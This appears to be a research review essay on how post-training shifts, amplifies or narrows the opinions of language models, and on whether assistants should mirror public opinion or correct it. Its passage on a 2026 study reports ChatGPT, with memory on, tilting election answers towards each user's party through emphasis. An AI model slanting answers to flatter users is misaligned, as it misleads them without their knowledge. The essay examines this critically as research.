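Dierking and colleagues also ran RLHF on Llama with disagreement among annotators, which they simulated by reversing the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. At the highest pressure, a β of 1,000, the models preferred the majority's side on 92% of questions when annotators were unanimous, 93% when they split 75/25, and 70% when they split 55/45.

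The minority view had already disappeared in the reward model. When trained on annotations split 75/25, the model scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, including most of those where the recorded preference went the other way. It had learned a general rule from the majority and treated the exceptions as noise. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, the reward model preserves the annotators' split and the next stage of training exaggerates it. In real training, minority views could be lost at both stages, since annotators disagree within questions as well as across them.

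The experiment fits the formula only loosely. A 55/45 split should give a reward gap of about 0.20, but the reward models' median gaps were no larger than 0.01. The multiple-choice results are also shaky, because after RLHF the models put less than half of their probability on the answer letters on average. However, written answers showed the same trend in the default. With unanimous annotators, the average rating rose from 4.42 to 6.16 when β was raised from 5 to 1,000, on a scale where 7 means full agreement with the trained side.

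### Which stage does what

In ordinary post-training, supervised fine-tuning seems to cause most of the change in models' opinions. Bhatia and colleagues found that it changed models' stances early in training. They then applied preference training to the same models with two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and describe the further change as minimal. They tested PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, as well as DPO and its relative SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model.

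"Minimal" is a little too strong for some of their results. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive reply by 20 percentage points under PPO and 27 under SimPO, but only 1 under DPO. Still, the general pattern agrees with two results based on surveys from other countries. More RLHF hardly changed whose opinions an Anthropic model resembled, and almost all of the narrowing in Tülu 3's answers happened during supervised fine-tuning.

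The formula may explain why preference training often changes so little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected replies in both datasets usually took similar stances and differed mostly in style. If a stance earns no extra reward, the gap is zero, and training leaves the odds unchanged whatever β is.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO on these pairs strongly amplified support for immigration in a small Llama model that already leaned that way. When the pairs favoured opposition, which the model rarely expressed, the model moved only part of the way towards it. SimPO moved the model less than DPO did, and PPO hardly moved it. The researchers attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. Preference training can therefore change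 opinions considerably, but only if the pairs differ in stance and the training settings allow the model to shift.

The loss of variety in a model's text follows a similar pattern, although its timing depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied three kinds of post-training on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The Think version was trained on long reasoning examples generated by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's supervised stage and was then trained on a broader set of examples. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers collected 16 replies and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

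| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO removed little more. Instruct regained some diversity from its broader examples, then lost more to DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter as much as the method. Their comparison can't fully separate the two, because Instruct's supervised stage began from a model that had already lost diversity.

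A model's text can become less diverse without its opinions becoming less diverse. Some of the diversity lost in post-training was wrong answers to mathematics problems, which is a desirable loss. Two replies can also express the same opinion in different words. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its diversity, yet its replies still contradicted one another. The researchers couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected a range of stances or incoherence. Instruct's replies mostly stopped contradicting one another, which looks more like a collapse onto one view.

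Turning off Think's written reasoning did not restore its diversity, evidently because the change came after training. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning reduced amplification, because their models had reasoned during training as well.

RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does little by itself to narrow a model's range, at least when the rewards concern other things. It also has trouble widening that range. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned a model until their film quotation was almost impossible for it to produce, and all-or-nothing rewards then failed to bring the quotation back. This fits the formula, in which a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever the reward. A view that supervised fine-tuning has nearly removed may be just as hard to recover in later stages.

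### Annotators, guidelines and the assistant character

Neither the formula nor the controlled experiments explain why assistants from different developers lean in similar directions. People often attribute this to the annotators. OpenAI's early crowdworkers were young and mostly college-educated, and its models' opinions came to resemble those of liberal, educated Americans. The annotators' preferences set the sign and size of every reward gap, so they could cause such a lean.

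But the evidence that annotators' choices between replies are the main cause of the shift in opinions is weak. Common preference datasets contain few pairs that differ in stance. The open assistants trained on GPT-4's preferences moved towards American opinion relative to Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion, as Llama 2 Chat did with human raters. Annotators probably have more influence when they write demonstrations, since most of the movement happens during supervised fine-tuning.

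Hiring a representative panel of annotators would correct the direction of the shift but wouldn't prevent the exaggeration. If the public splits 60/40 and the annotators match it exactly, a β of 5 still turns an evenly divided base model into one that gives the majority view 88% of the time.

The annotator or demonstrator is increasingly another model, which can pass on opinions in ways that are hard to spot. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers. In every comparison, the smaller models differed in the same direction as their teachers, even though the training data included no questions about opinions. A leaning shared by many assistants could therefore have spread from a few widely copied models.

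Written guidelines may matter more than annotators' personal views, because they can lead people with different views to choose the same reply. Suppose annotators split 60/40 on immigration, but their instructions tell them to prefer neutral replies, and 95% comply. The reward gap between a neutral reply and a partisan one is then ln 19, over seven times the gap that the 60/40 split would produce between the two sides. Even if only 10% of the base model's replies were neutral, a β of 2 would raise that share to about 98%.

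A developer's guidelines can also indirectly affect other developers' models. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat makes models neutral because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. But a guideline about opinions evidently doesn't always produce the opinions its writers intended. Anthropic's early model gave answers that resembled American opinion, even though its principles included considering perspectives from outside the US. None of these studies trained the same model under different guidelines, which would be the most direct test of their effect.

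The remaining explanation is that post-training selects one character, the assistant, from the many speakers a base model can imitate. This would explain shifts on subjects absent from the training data, such as the change in GPT-4.1's views on criminal justice after training on answers about economics. A model that infers what kind of person gives those answers would also adopt the rest of that person's politics. Dierking and colleagues' results fit this explanation in one respect, since one-sided training on other subjects carried over completely to work and family.

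They fit less well in another way, because the models' recognition of the answer an opposing character would give fell from 76% to 11%. If training had only changed which character the model plays by default, it should still have known that answer. Much of this knowledge seems to have survived, since the models could still argue the other side in their own words and recovered quickly after recognition training. The assistant character may therefore explain how a lean spreads between subjects, while the pressure of training may explain how strong the lean becomes and how hard it is for a user to get past.

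## Reflecting a population's opinions

Post-training tends to exaggerate whichever opinions its data favour, so a developer who wants an assistant to reflect public opinion has to aim for that. Sorensen and colleagues call this goal distributional pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for any prompt, it is as likely as that population to give each response.

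The definition requires a model to express each opinion as often as the population does. If 97% of people agree on something, the model should agree 97% of the time, and a more varied model would match them less well. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works on the subject, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) also point out that surveys only estimate a population's opinions, and that the estimates are less certain for smaller groups.

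### The case for reflecting

In a democracy each adult has one vote, however educated they are and however much they post online. Many people who want assistants to reflect public opinion are extending this idea of equal standing. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes it a formal requirement. For each answer, the model's probability of giving it is divided by the share of the population that favours it. The smallest of these ratios measures how proportional the model is, and it reaches 1 only when the model matches every group's share. In the earlier example, preference training turned a 60/40 split among annotators into 88/12. The ratio is 1.47 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority, so the minority's view gets less than a third of its proportional share.

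One way to meet the requirement is to pick a member of the population at random for each question and answer as that person would. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, under a standard simplified model of preferences, the assistant does what people want when they all agree, and nobody gains by misreporting their views. A person's report only matters when they are picked, and a false report would then give them a worse answer than the one they prefer. Activists therefore can't gain extra influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, as they could if the developer added up everyone's ratings.

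A second argument is distrust of developers, since a few companies make the assistants that most people use. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes alignment as a governance problem that requires "legitimate normative input" from the people affected. Matching a survey would stop developers from choosing each opinion themselves, but so would other procedures. The paper's example is Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public deliberate on the written principles that guide training. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard benchmarks. The participants chose rules for the assistant and did not ask it to voice opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. Distrust of developers is therefore a reason for public control, and matching a survey is only one form of it.

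Sorensen and colleagues also want to preserve minority views. They argue that preference training treats disagreement as noise around an average, when it is information about people. They add that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. If a widely used assistant always gives the majority's answer, a view held by 40% of the public could disappear from millions of conversations.

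The most practical argument comes from survey research. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, suggest that researchers could use a model's simulated answers to try out questions, decide which groups to sample more heavily and test their analysis before a survey begins. They don't propose replacing human respondents. A model that gives only majority answers is little use for this. The argument supports building a research tool, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should tell someone who asks about immigration. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that distributional pluralism may be undesirable in controlled settings such as customer support.

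### Choosing the population

The training corpus is the easiest target to match, because a base model already approximates its opinions. But the people who wrote it are not a random sample of the public, and those who wrote more have more influence on the model. Suppose 30% of a town's adults support a new road, and each supporter writes five times as many posts about it as each opponent. Supporters then write 68% of the posts, and a model that matches the corpus will get the town's majority wrong. If 50 websites also reprint one supporter's article and the developer doesn't remove the duplicates, the model is trained on that article 50 times. The corpus is therefore an unsuitable target for anyone who wants each person's opinion to count equally.

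A country's adults fit the argument from equal standing best. They live under the same laws and vote on them, and survey organisations already weight their answers. Researchers also seem to favour countries because of the surveys available. Wu and Bodhwani found 18 cases of research on matching a specified population's opinion distribution, counting some papers more than once. Ten used countries or regions, five used groups such as age bands, and three used an undivided population. A national target still leaves some people out, such as those who hope to immigrate when the question is about immigration.

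A world target would include them, but someone must then decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each country. Many questions also lack survey answers in many countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) presents a way to estimate a population's opinions without training on survey results and tests it on 28,763 combinations of country and question. Such estimates could fill gaps, but a developer who trained on them would be matching a model's guesses about a population rather than the population's own answers.

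Another option is to match the opinions of the people who use the product. These are the people the assistant talks to, but they are a self-selected group. If the default puts off religious users and some of them leave, religious opinions will have less weight in the next survey of users, and the default will move further away from them. This option also leaves out people who never use the assistant but live with its effects on public debate.

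Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets these weights holds power, and point out that standard RLHF already sets them through the choice of annotators. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a model trained with RLHF behaves on average as if a randomly drawn annotator had chosen each answer. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a β of 1 and an evenly divided base model preserve the annotators' 60/40 split. So if a developer doesn't choose a reference population, its annotators become that population.

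### Common views, strong views and single answers

Popularity doesn't make a view right, which is clearest on questions of fact. *Demographic Pluralism* gives the example of vaccination, where attitudes vary with trust in institutions, religious belief and personal experience even when the medical evidence is clear. If a fifth of a country wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous, an assistant that expresses views in proportion to their support would tell one parent in five to avoid it. Equal standing gives people an equal say in what a society does, but it doesn't make their beliefs equally accurate.

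Sorensen and colleagues suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers to keep out harmful opinions. Suppose the public splits 54/36/10 and the developer excludes the 10% view as unreasonable. The model can then match the other two views, rescaled to 60/40. But this lets the developer decide which opinions count, and people who distrust developers wanted to take that decision away from them.

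The share of people who hold an opinion also doesn't show how strongly they hold it. Suppose 90 people would value an assistant's jokes about a religion at one point each, and ten believers would value the absence of those jokes at 20 points each. Never telling the jokes is worth 200 points in total, and always telling them is worth 90. Following the preference of a person picked at random each time, called a random dictatorship, averages 101 points, about half the maximum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly in cases like this, where a majority's weak preference usually prevails over a minority's strong one.

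They looked for this pattern in data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. They generally did not find it, and the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. But in the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, it left some people worse off than a coin toss between replies would have. Standard RLHF and a rule that maximised total welfare did too, so proportional answers are not especially harmful. Guaranteeing every person a minimum removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare. No rule can fully satisfy groups that want opposite things, just as no single default could match both American and Jordanian opinion on alcohol.

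The most serious problem with an assistant that answers in proportion to a population's opinions is that the proportions only show up across many conversations. Someone who asks once whether the country should admit fewer immigrants gets a "yes" or a "no", with no sign that the next person may get the opposite answer. The answer may change if they ask again tomorrow, and because each answer is drawn separately, a later question about refugees in the same conversation could produce advice that contradicts the first reply. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that opinionated or inconsistent advice from language models affects people's own judgements. Proportional answers may therefore give each citizen's opinion equal weight, but chance decides which opinion influences each user.

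### What Condorcet's jury theorem supports

Some people also defend public opinion for its accuracy rather than its fairness, arguing that crowds are wise. The best-known argument of this kind is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, sets out its conditions: there are two possible answers, one of them correct; every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly; and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

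If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98%. An assistant that picks one of the 101 at random and repeats that person's answer is right only 60% of the time, and adding voters doesn't help. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule minimises errors under these conditions if both answers were equally likely to begin with. Someone who relies on the theorem should therefore want the assistant to give the majority's answer every time. That would be a form of default collapse, which distributional pluralism rules out whenever people disagree.

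The argument for trusting the majority depends on voters judging independently, which they rarely do. Their errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. *Jury Theorems* lists common causes such as shared evidence, language and assumptions. If all 101 voters copy their answer from a newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. The people whose writing makes up a training corpus read, quote and copy one another, so millions of documents may contain far fewer independent judgements. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode or even reverse the majority's advantage. For example, if independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

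It is hard to satisfy one condition without violating another. If the newspaper prints a misleading report, the remaining errors among people who have read it may well be independent, but most of those people will be wrong. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that the near-certainty implied by the theorem is unrealistic for large electorates.

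The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is a correct answer to whether immigration lowered wages in a particular trade. But whether the country should admit fewer immigrants also depends on values, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. *Jury Theorems* notes that a standard the society had already settled on would do, so the answer needn't be a timeless moral truth. The question may still be too vague, because "should" could refer to the public good or to what citizens want. The invented survey from earlier also had three answers, none of which won a majority. The case for matching shares therefore has to rest on fairness, because the jury theorem supports the majority's answer where it applies and offers no guidance elsewhere.

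### Reporting the shares

Defenders of reflection can avoid many of these problems by having the assistant report the distribution of opinions instead of voicing opinions drawn from it. This counts each citizen once, shows every user the minority views and gives the same answer each time. The assistant can also report mistaken beliefs without endorsing them, for example by saying that a fifth of the public distrusts a vaccine and adding that the evidence shows it is safe. For answers that cover several positions, Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest stating how much support each position has. They cautioned in 2024 that models struggled with this, but post-trained models have since proved better at estimating opinion than at simulating it.

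To report opinions, the assistant still has to choose a population, but it can name the one it chose, and a user who cares about another country can ask. The main weakness of reporting is that a percentage doesn't answer someone who wants to know what the country should do. An assistant that gives only the figures takes no side, so in practice the developer has combined a factual report with abstention. Strict reflection, where the model itself expresses each side's views in proportion to their support, then matters mostly for simulation and for tasks such as writing many fictional characters.

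### Training on survey shares

Developers who do want a model to produce a population's spread can train it on survey results. Suh and colleagues built a dataset for this called SubPOP, with 3,362 questions. They trained on 3,229 of them, from Pew surveys, and on the answers of 22 American groups such as Republicans, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. Each training example names a group, asks a question and lists lettered answers. The target is the share of the group that chose each answer, and training minimises the forward KL divergence:

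loss = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over the answers, p is the share of the group that chose an answer, and q is the probability the model gives it. The loss grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. If a group splits 60/40, a model at 50/50 has a loss of 0.02 and a model at 99/1 has a loss of 1.18. Ordinary fine-tuning on each group's most common answer would instead push the model towards 100/0.

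The researchers tested the trained models on about 500 contentious OpinionQA questions held out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the groups' real answers and those of the two versions of Llama 2 7B (lower is closer).

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before | 0.173 | 0.206 |
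| Base model, after | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model, before | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Chat model, after | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Even split | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before training, the chat model was much further from the real answers than an even split across the options would be, because it put most of its probability on one letter. After training, it nearly caught up with the base model on OpinionQA, though a larger gap remained on the General Social Survey. Training therefore largely reversed this model's loss of spread, at least on survey questions. The chat and base models were still more than three times as far from the real answers as a fresh sample of the same people would be. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that another of their models, Mistral 7B, would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance on OpinionQA from 0.096 to 0.07.

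Most of the improvement came from training on the share of each group that chose each answer. When the researchers trained the base model on only each group's most common answer, its distance on OpinionQA fell just from 0.173 to 0.163. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on individual respondents' answers flattened the differences between countries.

The gains also extended to groups absent from SubPOP's training data. For people over 65, the distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The trained model's answers also followed the group named in the prompt, unlike the base model's. This matters because a model can match national opinion and still misrepresent particular groups.

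SubPOP was a research project on predicting survey answers, and its tests used only answer letters. A model's written answers often differ from the letters it picks, so the tests don't show whether the trained chat model would also express varied opinions in conversation. A developer who wanted a national default would also have to weight each group's answers by its size, which works for groups that don't overlap, such as age bands, but not for a list that contains both women and Catholics.

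### Training towards a target mix

Stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, works on written replies and keeps the rest of preference training in place. The developer specifies a target mix of stances, and training maximises:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(model, base model) − (1/η) × KL(model's stance mix, target mix)

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective. The last one penalises the model for straying from the target, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. The best solution gives each stance this share:

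final share = (share after ordinary training)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a / Z

Here a = β/(β + η), and Z makes the shares add up to 1. The result is a weighted geometric average of the mix ordinary training would produce and the mix the developer asked for. Suppose ordinary training would give 95/5, the target is 60/40, and β and η are equal, so a is one half. The majority stance gets √(0.95 × 0.60) = 0.755 and the minority stance gets √(0.05 × 0.40) = 0.141. Dividing each by their sum gives about 84/16, which is well short of the target because a geometric average stays closer to a lopsided mix than an ordinary average would. Raising a to 0.9 gives 66/34.

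The penalty changes only how often each stance appears. Among replies that take the same stance, training still favours those with the highest reward, so the replies can be as clear and polite as before. The penalty also stops a minority stance from disappearing under strong training. In the earlier example, annotators who split 60/40 produced a reward gap of ln 1.5. With that gap, ordinary training approaches 100% for the majority view as β grows. If the penalty is added with a 60/40 target and η at 1, the odds instead approach 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about a 69/31 mix.

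Dierking and colleagues have tested the method only twice, on one model with 8 billion parameters. In each run, a reward model rewarded one side of a cultural value, such as indulgence, while the target applied to another value, such as individualism. The model wrote eight replies to each question, and a judge model placed them on a seven-point scale between the two sides. Over training, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. Most of the improvement in the second run came from fewer neutral replies, which the target had excluded. On the rewarded values, which had no target, the replies still collapsed towards the rewarded side, whose share rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second.

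These tests leave large gaps. The judge that guided the training also measured its success, and the researchers invented the targets rather than taking them from a survey. They also matched the mix of stances across all questions about a value rather than on each question, because users don't need an assistant to change its stance whenever they repeat a request. But a model could then meet a 50/50 target by always favouring the individual on questions about work and the group on questions about family. Its answers would be consistent but might not match the population's opinions on either subject. The formula above applies to each question separately, so it doesn't guarantee the result of the version they tested.

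### Reflecting the user's own side

An assistant could also match the opinions of each user's own group, or of the user alone. Wu and Bodhwani treat this personalisation as a separate goal from representing a population, because success at one doesn't imply success at the other. Suppose half of a country's users are Democrats, 80% of whom favour a policy, and half are Republicans, 20% of whom do. If the assistant gives every user their own party's majority answer, half of its replies favour the policy, which matches national opinion, but members of each party only see replies on one side.

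Personalisation is attractive because it spares users from an arbitrary view they don't share, and people already choose newspapers that suit them. But it risks flattering users. An assistant that learns someone's politics and repeats it back will seem agreeable and insightful while giving them no reason to reconsider. Unlike a newspaper reader, the user may not know about the slant.

In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested for such a slant in the answers ChatGPT gave 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent election questions through each user's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations turned on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the administration's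 record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two judge models from different companies, which were not told whether memory had been on, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources did not differ substantially.

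The shift is small, and CITP describes the analysis as preliminary. Some of it may come from relevance rather than flattery. A user who has often discussed grocery bills may get more about prices, which could happen to favour one party. Still, the users had not asked for answers that suited their side, and a difference in emphasis is harder to notice than a recommendation. Audits that query a model without any user history would miss the effect. An average over all users would also miss it, because the shifts towards Democrats and Republicans largely cancel out.

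## Overriding the opinions in the corpus

Web text includes claims that vaccines cause autism and that some ethnic groups are inferior to others, and an assistant that reflected public opinion could repeat them. Few people would object if a developer trained these claims out of a model. It is harder to justify doing so in a way that wouldn't also allow the developer to take a side on abortion or taxes.

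### What each reason for correction permits

The simplest reason to correct an opinion is that it is false. Large studies have repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism, so a developer can train the model to say so and explain the evidence. This evidence doesn't settle whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children, because that also depends on how much weight parents' choices deserve.

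The case for reflecting public opinion starts from the principle that every citizen counts equally, so it can't easily support an assistant that tells some citizens they count for less. A developer can therefore correct prejudice by stopping the model from endorsing claims that an ethnic group is inferior or treating members of a group worse. But this principle doesn't justify hiding how common the prejudice is, and it doesn't settle disputes over university quotas, where both sides may appeal to it.

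Preventing harm can justify withholding true statements as well as false ones. A developer may want the model to withhold an accurate, easy recipe for a poison. A belief can be dangerous without being false, so preventing harm is a better reason for silence or a warning than for contradicting the belief. People could also stretch this reason to suppress almost any political opinion. For example, someone who expects a rival party's tax plan to ruin the country could use it to justify suppressing support for the plan.

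A developer may also want to correct for a corpus that misrepresents people. Suppose 30% of a country's engineers are women, but only 5% of the engineers in the training text are. The developer can train the model towards the 30% figure, or train it to answer "the text doesn't say" when someone asks whether an unnamed engineer is a man. Correcting the error doesn't justify training the model to claim that half of engineers are women, because the target is the real figure. Where the corpus misrepresents people's opinions, correcting the model means making it reflect the opinions people actually hold. In the earlier example of a town road, a corrected model would express support as often as the town's adults do, rather than as often as their posts do.

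### Facts, moral judgements and policies

Evidence can show that a factual belief is wrong, but it can't alone settle a moral judgement about what is right or how people deserve to be treated. Most policy preferences depend on both factual beliefs and moral judgements.

Suppose economists agree (the figures here are invented) that raising the minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour would give 100,000 workers an average of $3,000 more a year and eliminate 2,000 jobs paying $24,000 a year each. The gains come to $300 million a year and the losses to $48 million. One person supports the rise because the gains exceed the losses. Another accepts every figure but opposes the rise because a few people would lose their whole income. An assistant can correct someone who says that the rise would eliminate no jobs, but it can't use the economists' agreement to tell these two people which of them is right.

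The word "inferior" can also combine a factual claim with a moral one. Someone who calls a group inferior may mean that it scores lower on some test for genetic reasons, that its members deserve fewer rights, or both. Evidence can refute the claim about genes, but the claim about rights needs a moral answer, since nobody's right to vote should depend on a test score.

### When a question is settled

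Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that can be conclusively verified or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. They define a reasonable answer as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or that large parts of the population would accept. The "or" in the second definition is a problem because a belief that evidence has refuted still counts as reasonable if enough people hold it.

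A teacher can teach a question directively, by trying to persuade pupils of one answer, or non-directively, by presenting the possible answers without trying to persuade. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about whether evidence or agreement should decide between the two. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) reviews several tests for choosing.

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open whenever enough people disagree about it. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, uses a formula that could turn this into a number. For a question with two answers:

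contention = 4 × (share giving one answer) × (share giving the other)

An even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. If a developer treated questions scoring below 0.5 as settled, a question would stay open until the smaller side fell below about 15%. The philosopher Robert Dearden rejected the behavioural criterion because it equates what is true with what some group regards as true. Children can disagree about the capital of a country without making the answer uncertain.

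Under the political criterion, which applies to moral questions, teachers should teach one answer if the public values of a liberal democratic state entail it, and leave the question open otherwise. Michael Hand, another philosopher of education, objects that these values limit what a state may enforce, whereas a teacher only gives advice. Public values also change. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which went from clearly wrong to controversial to clearly acceptable.

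Hand defends Dearden's epistemic criterion, under which a question is open only if people can hold contrary views on it without being "contrary to reason". He argues that schools should above all teach pupils to think rationally, and that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree implies that agreement, rather than evidence, justifies belief. In *Revisited* (2026), he surveys the objections to the criterion and still defends it.

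Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts a narrower version. He doubts that neutrality harms pupils' reasoning, since they may conclude that the teacher wants them to work out the answer. He applies the criterion only to "momentous" propositions, where being wrong has serious consequences. He also suggests that teachers should teach an answer directively only if experts agree on it, because teachers mostly pass on what others have established. Anders and Shudak go further and make disagreement among the relevant experts the decisive test.

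Tillson's argument applies to assistants better than Hand's does. Most users are adults asking a question, not students in a course on rational thinking. But a parent deciding about a vaccine has as much at stake when asking an assistant as when asking a teacher, and an assistant also depends mostly on what others have found out.

### Applying the tests to four questions

| Question | Behavioural criterion | Political criterion | Epistemic criterion | Expert agreement |
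|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Open if enough people believe it | Doesn't apply | Settled: no | Settled: no |
| Is an ethnic group inferior? | Depends on how common the prejudice is | Settled: no | Settled: no, if reason can settle moral questions | Settled on biology, but unclear who the experts on moral worth are |
| Should abortion be legal? | Open | Depends on the country and on how people read its values | Open | Open |
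| How high should the minimum wage be? | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The tests differ most clearly on vaccines. If 20% of people believe that vaccines cause autism, contention is 0.64, so a cut-off of 0.5 would leave the question open. An assistant following the behavioural criterion would then present the belief as possibly true, which is false balance. Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* reviews a book about the same problem in schools. The book recommends that teachers drop their neutrality on subjects such as evolution and global warming, where the public is divided but expert opinion is largely settled.

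The behavioural criterion does even worse on the question of whether an ethnic minority is inferior. If 90% of a society considers the minority inferior, contention is only 0.36, so the question would count as settled in favour of the prejudice. The political criterion gives the right answer in a liberal democracy, but it is little help to a developer whose users live under governments that reject equal citizenship.

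Anders and Shudak count abortion as an open question under the epistemic criterion, although the American constitution protected the right to an abortion when they wrote. If a country's constitution expresses its public values, the political criterion gave Americans a different result after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, even though the main moral arguments had not changed. The epistemic criterion is more stable, but someone still has to judge which views are contrary to reason. Some people on each side of the abortion debate would say that the other side's view is contrary to reason.

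None of the tests determines how high the minimum wage should be, but some parts of the question have better answers than others. *Truthful AI* (2021) suggests that an assistant could report every survey of economists or summarise the relevant arguments. It also suggests treating overconfident claims as negligent when evaluators can't settle the question. A model that said "A $15 minimum wage would eliminate no jobs" would fail this standard even if the statement later turned out to be true.

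### Who may choose the correction

Experts have the best claim to choose corrections of fact, but on moral questions the answer can depend on which experts are chosen. Doctors, theologians and constitutional lawyers, for example, may reach different conclusions about abortion. Developers see how their models fail and are responsible for fixing them, but they also have commercial and political interests. The public has the best claim to choose an assistant's values. Developers have consulted the public mainly by collecting people's moral verdicts and by asking them what rules the assistant should follow.

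Delphi, a model from the research institute AI2, shows the risks of collecting verdicts. Its developers trained it on large sets of moral judgements from crowd workers. Rystrøm gave it statements on American social issues and compared its answers with those of users of ISideWith, a website that matches voters to parties. He scored agreement as 1 minus the difference between the share of a group that said "yes" and the probability Delphi gave to "yes". Delphi's agreement with Democrats was 0.11 higher than its agreement with all users, and its agreement with Republicans was 0.14 lower. ISideWith's users aren't a representative sample, so these figures don't measure how far Delphi's answers were from public opinion. Delphi was also no less certain about divisive issues than about uncontroversial ones, so it hadn't learned which of its verdicts people dispute.

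### Asking the public for rules

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave. The sample was representative in age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, hateful remarks and statements that training couldn't implement, which left 275.

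They did not simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score:

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the principles Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723. Suppose group A contains 90% of participants and all of them support a rule, but only 60% of group B does. Overall support is 96%, but the score is 0.60, so the rule fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that this process is still a kind of majority rule. That is only partly fair, because no rule could qualify unless at least 72.3% of each group supported it. But while each group could block rules, neither could add one that the other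 rejected.

About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in which list they used. The two did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's list and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias on a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it.

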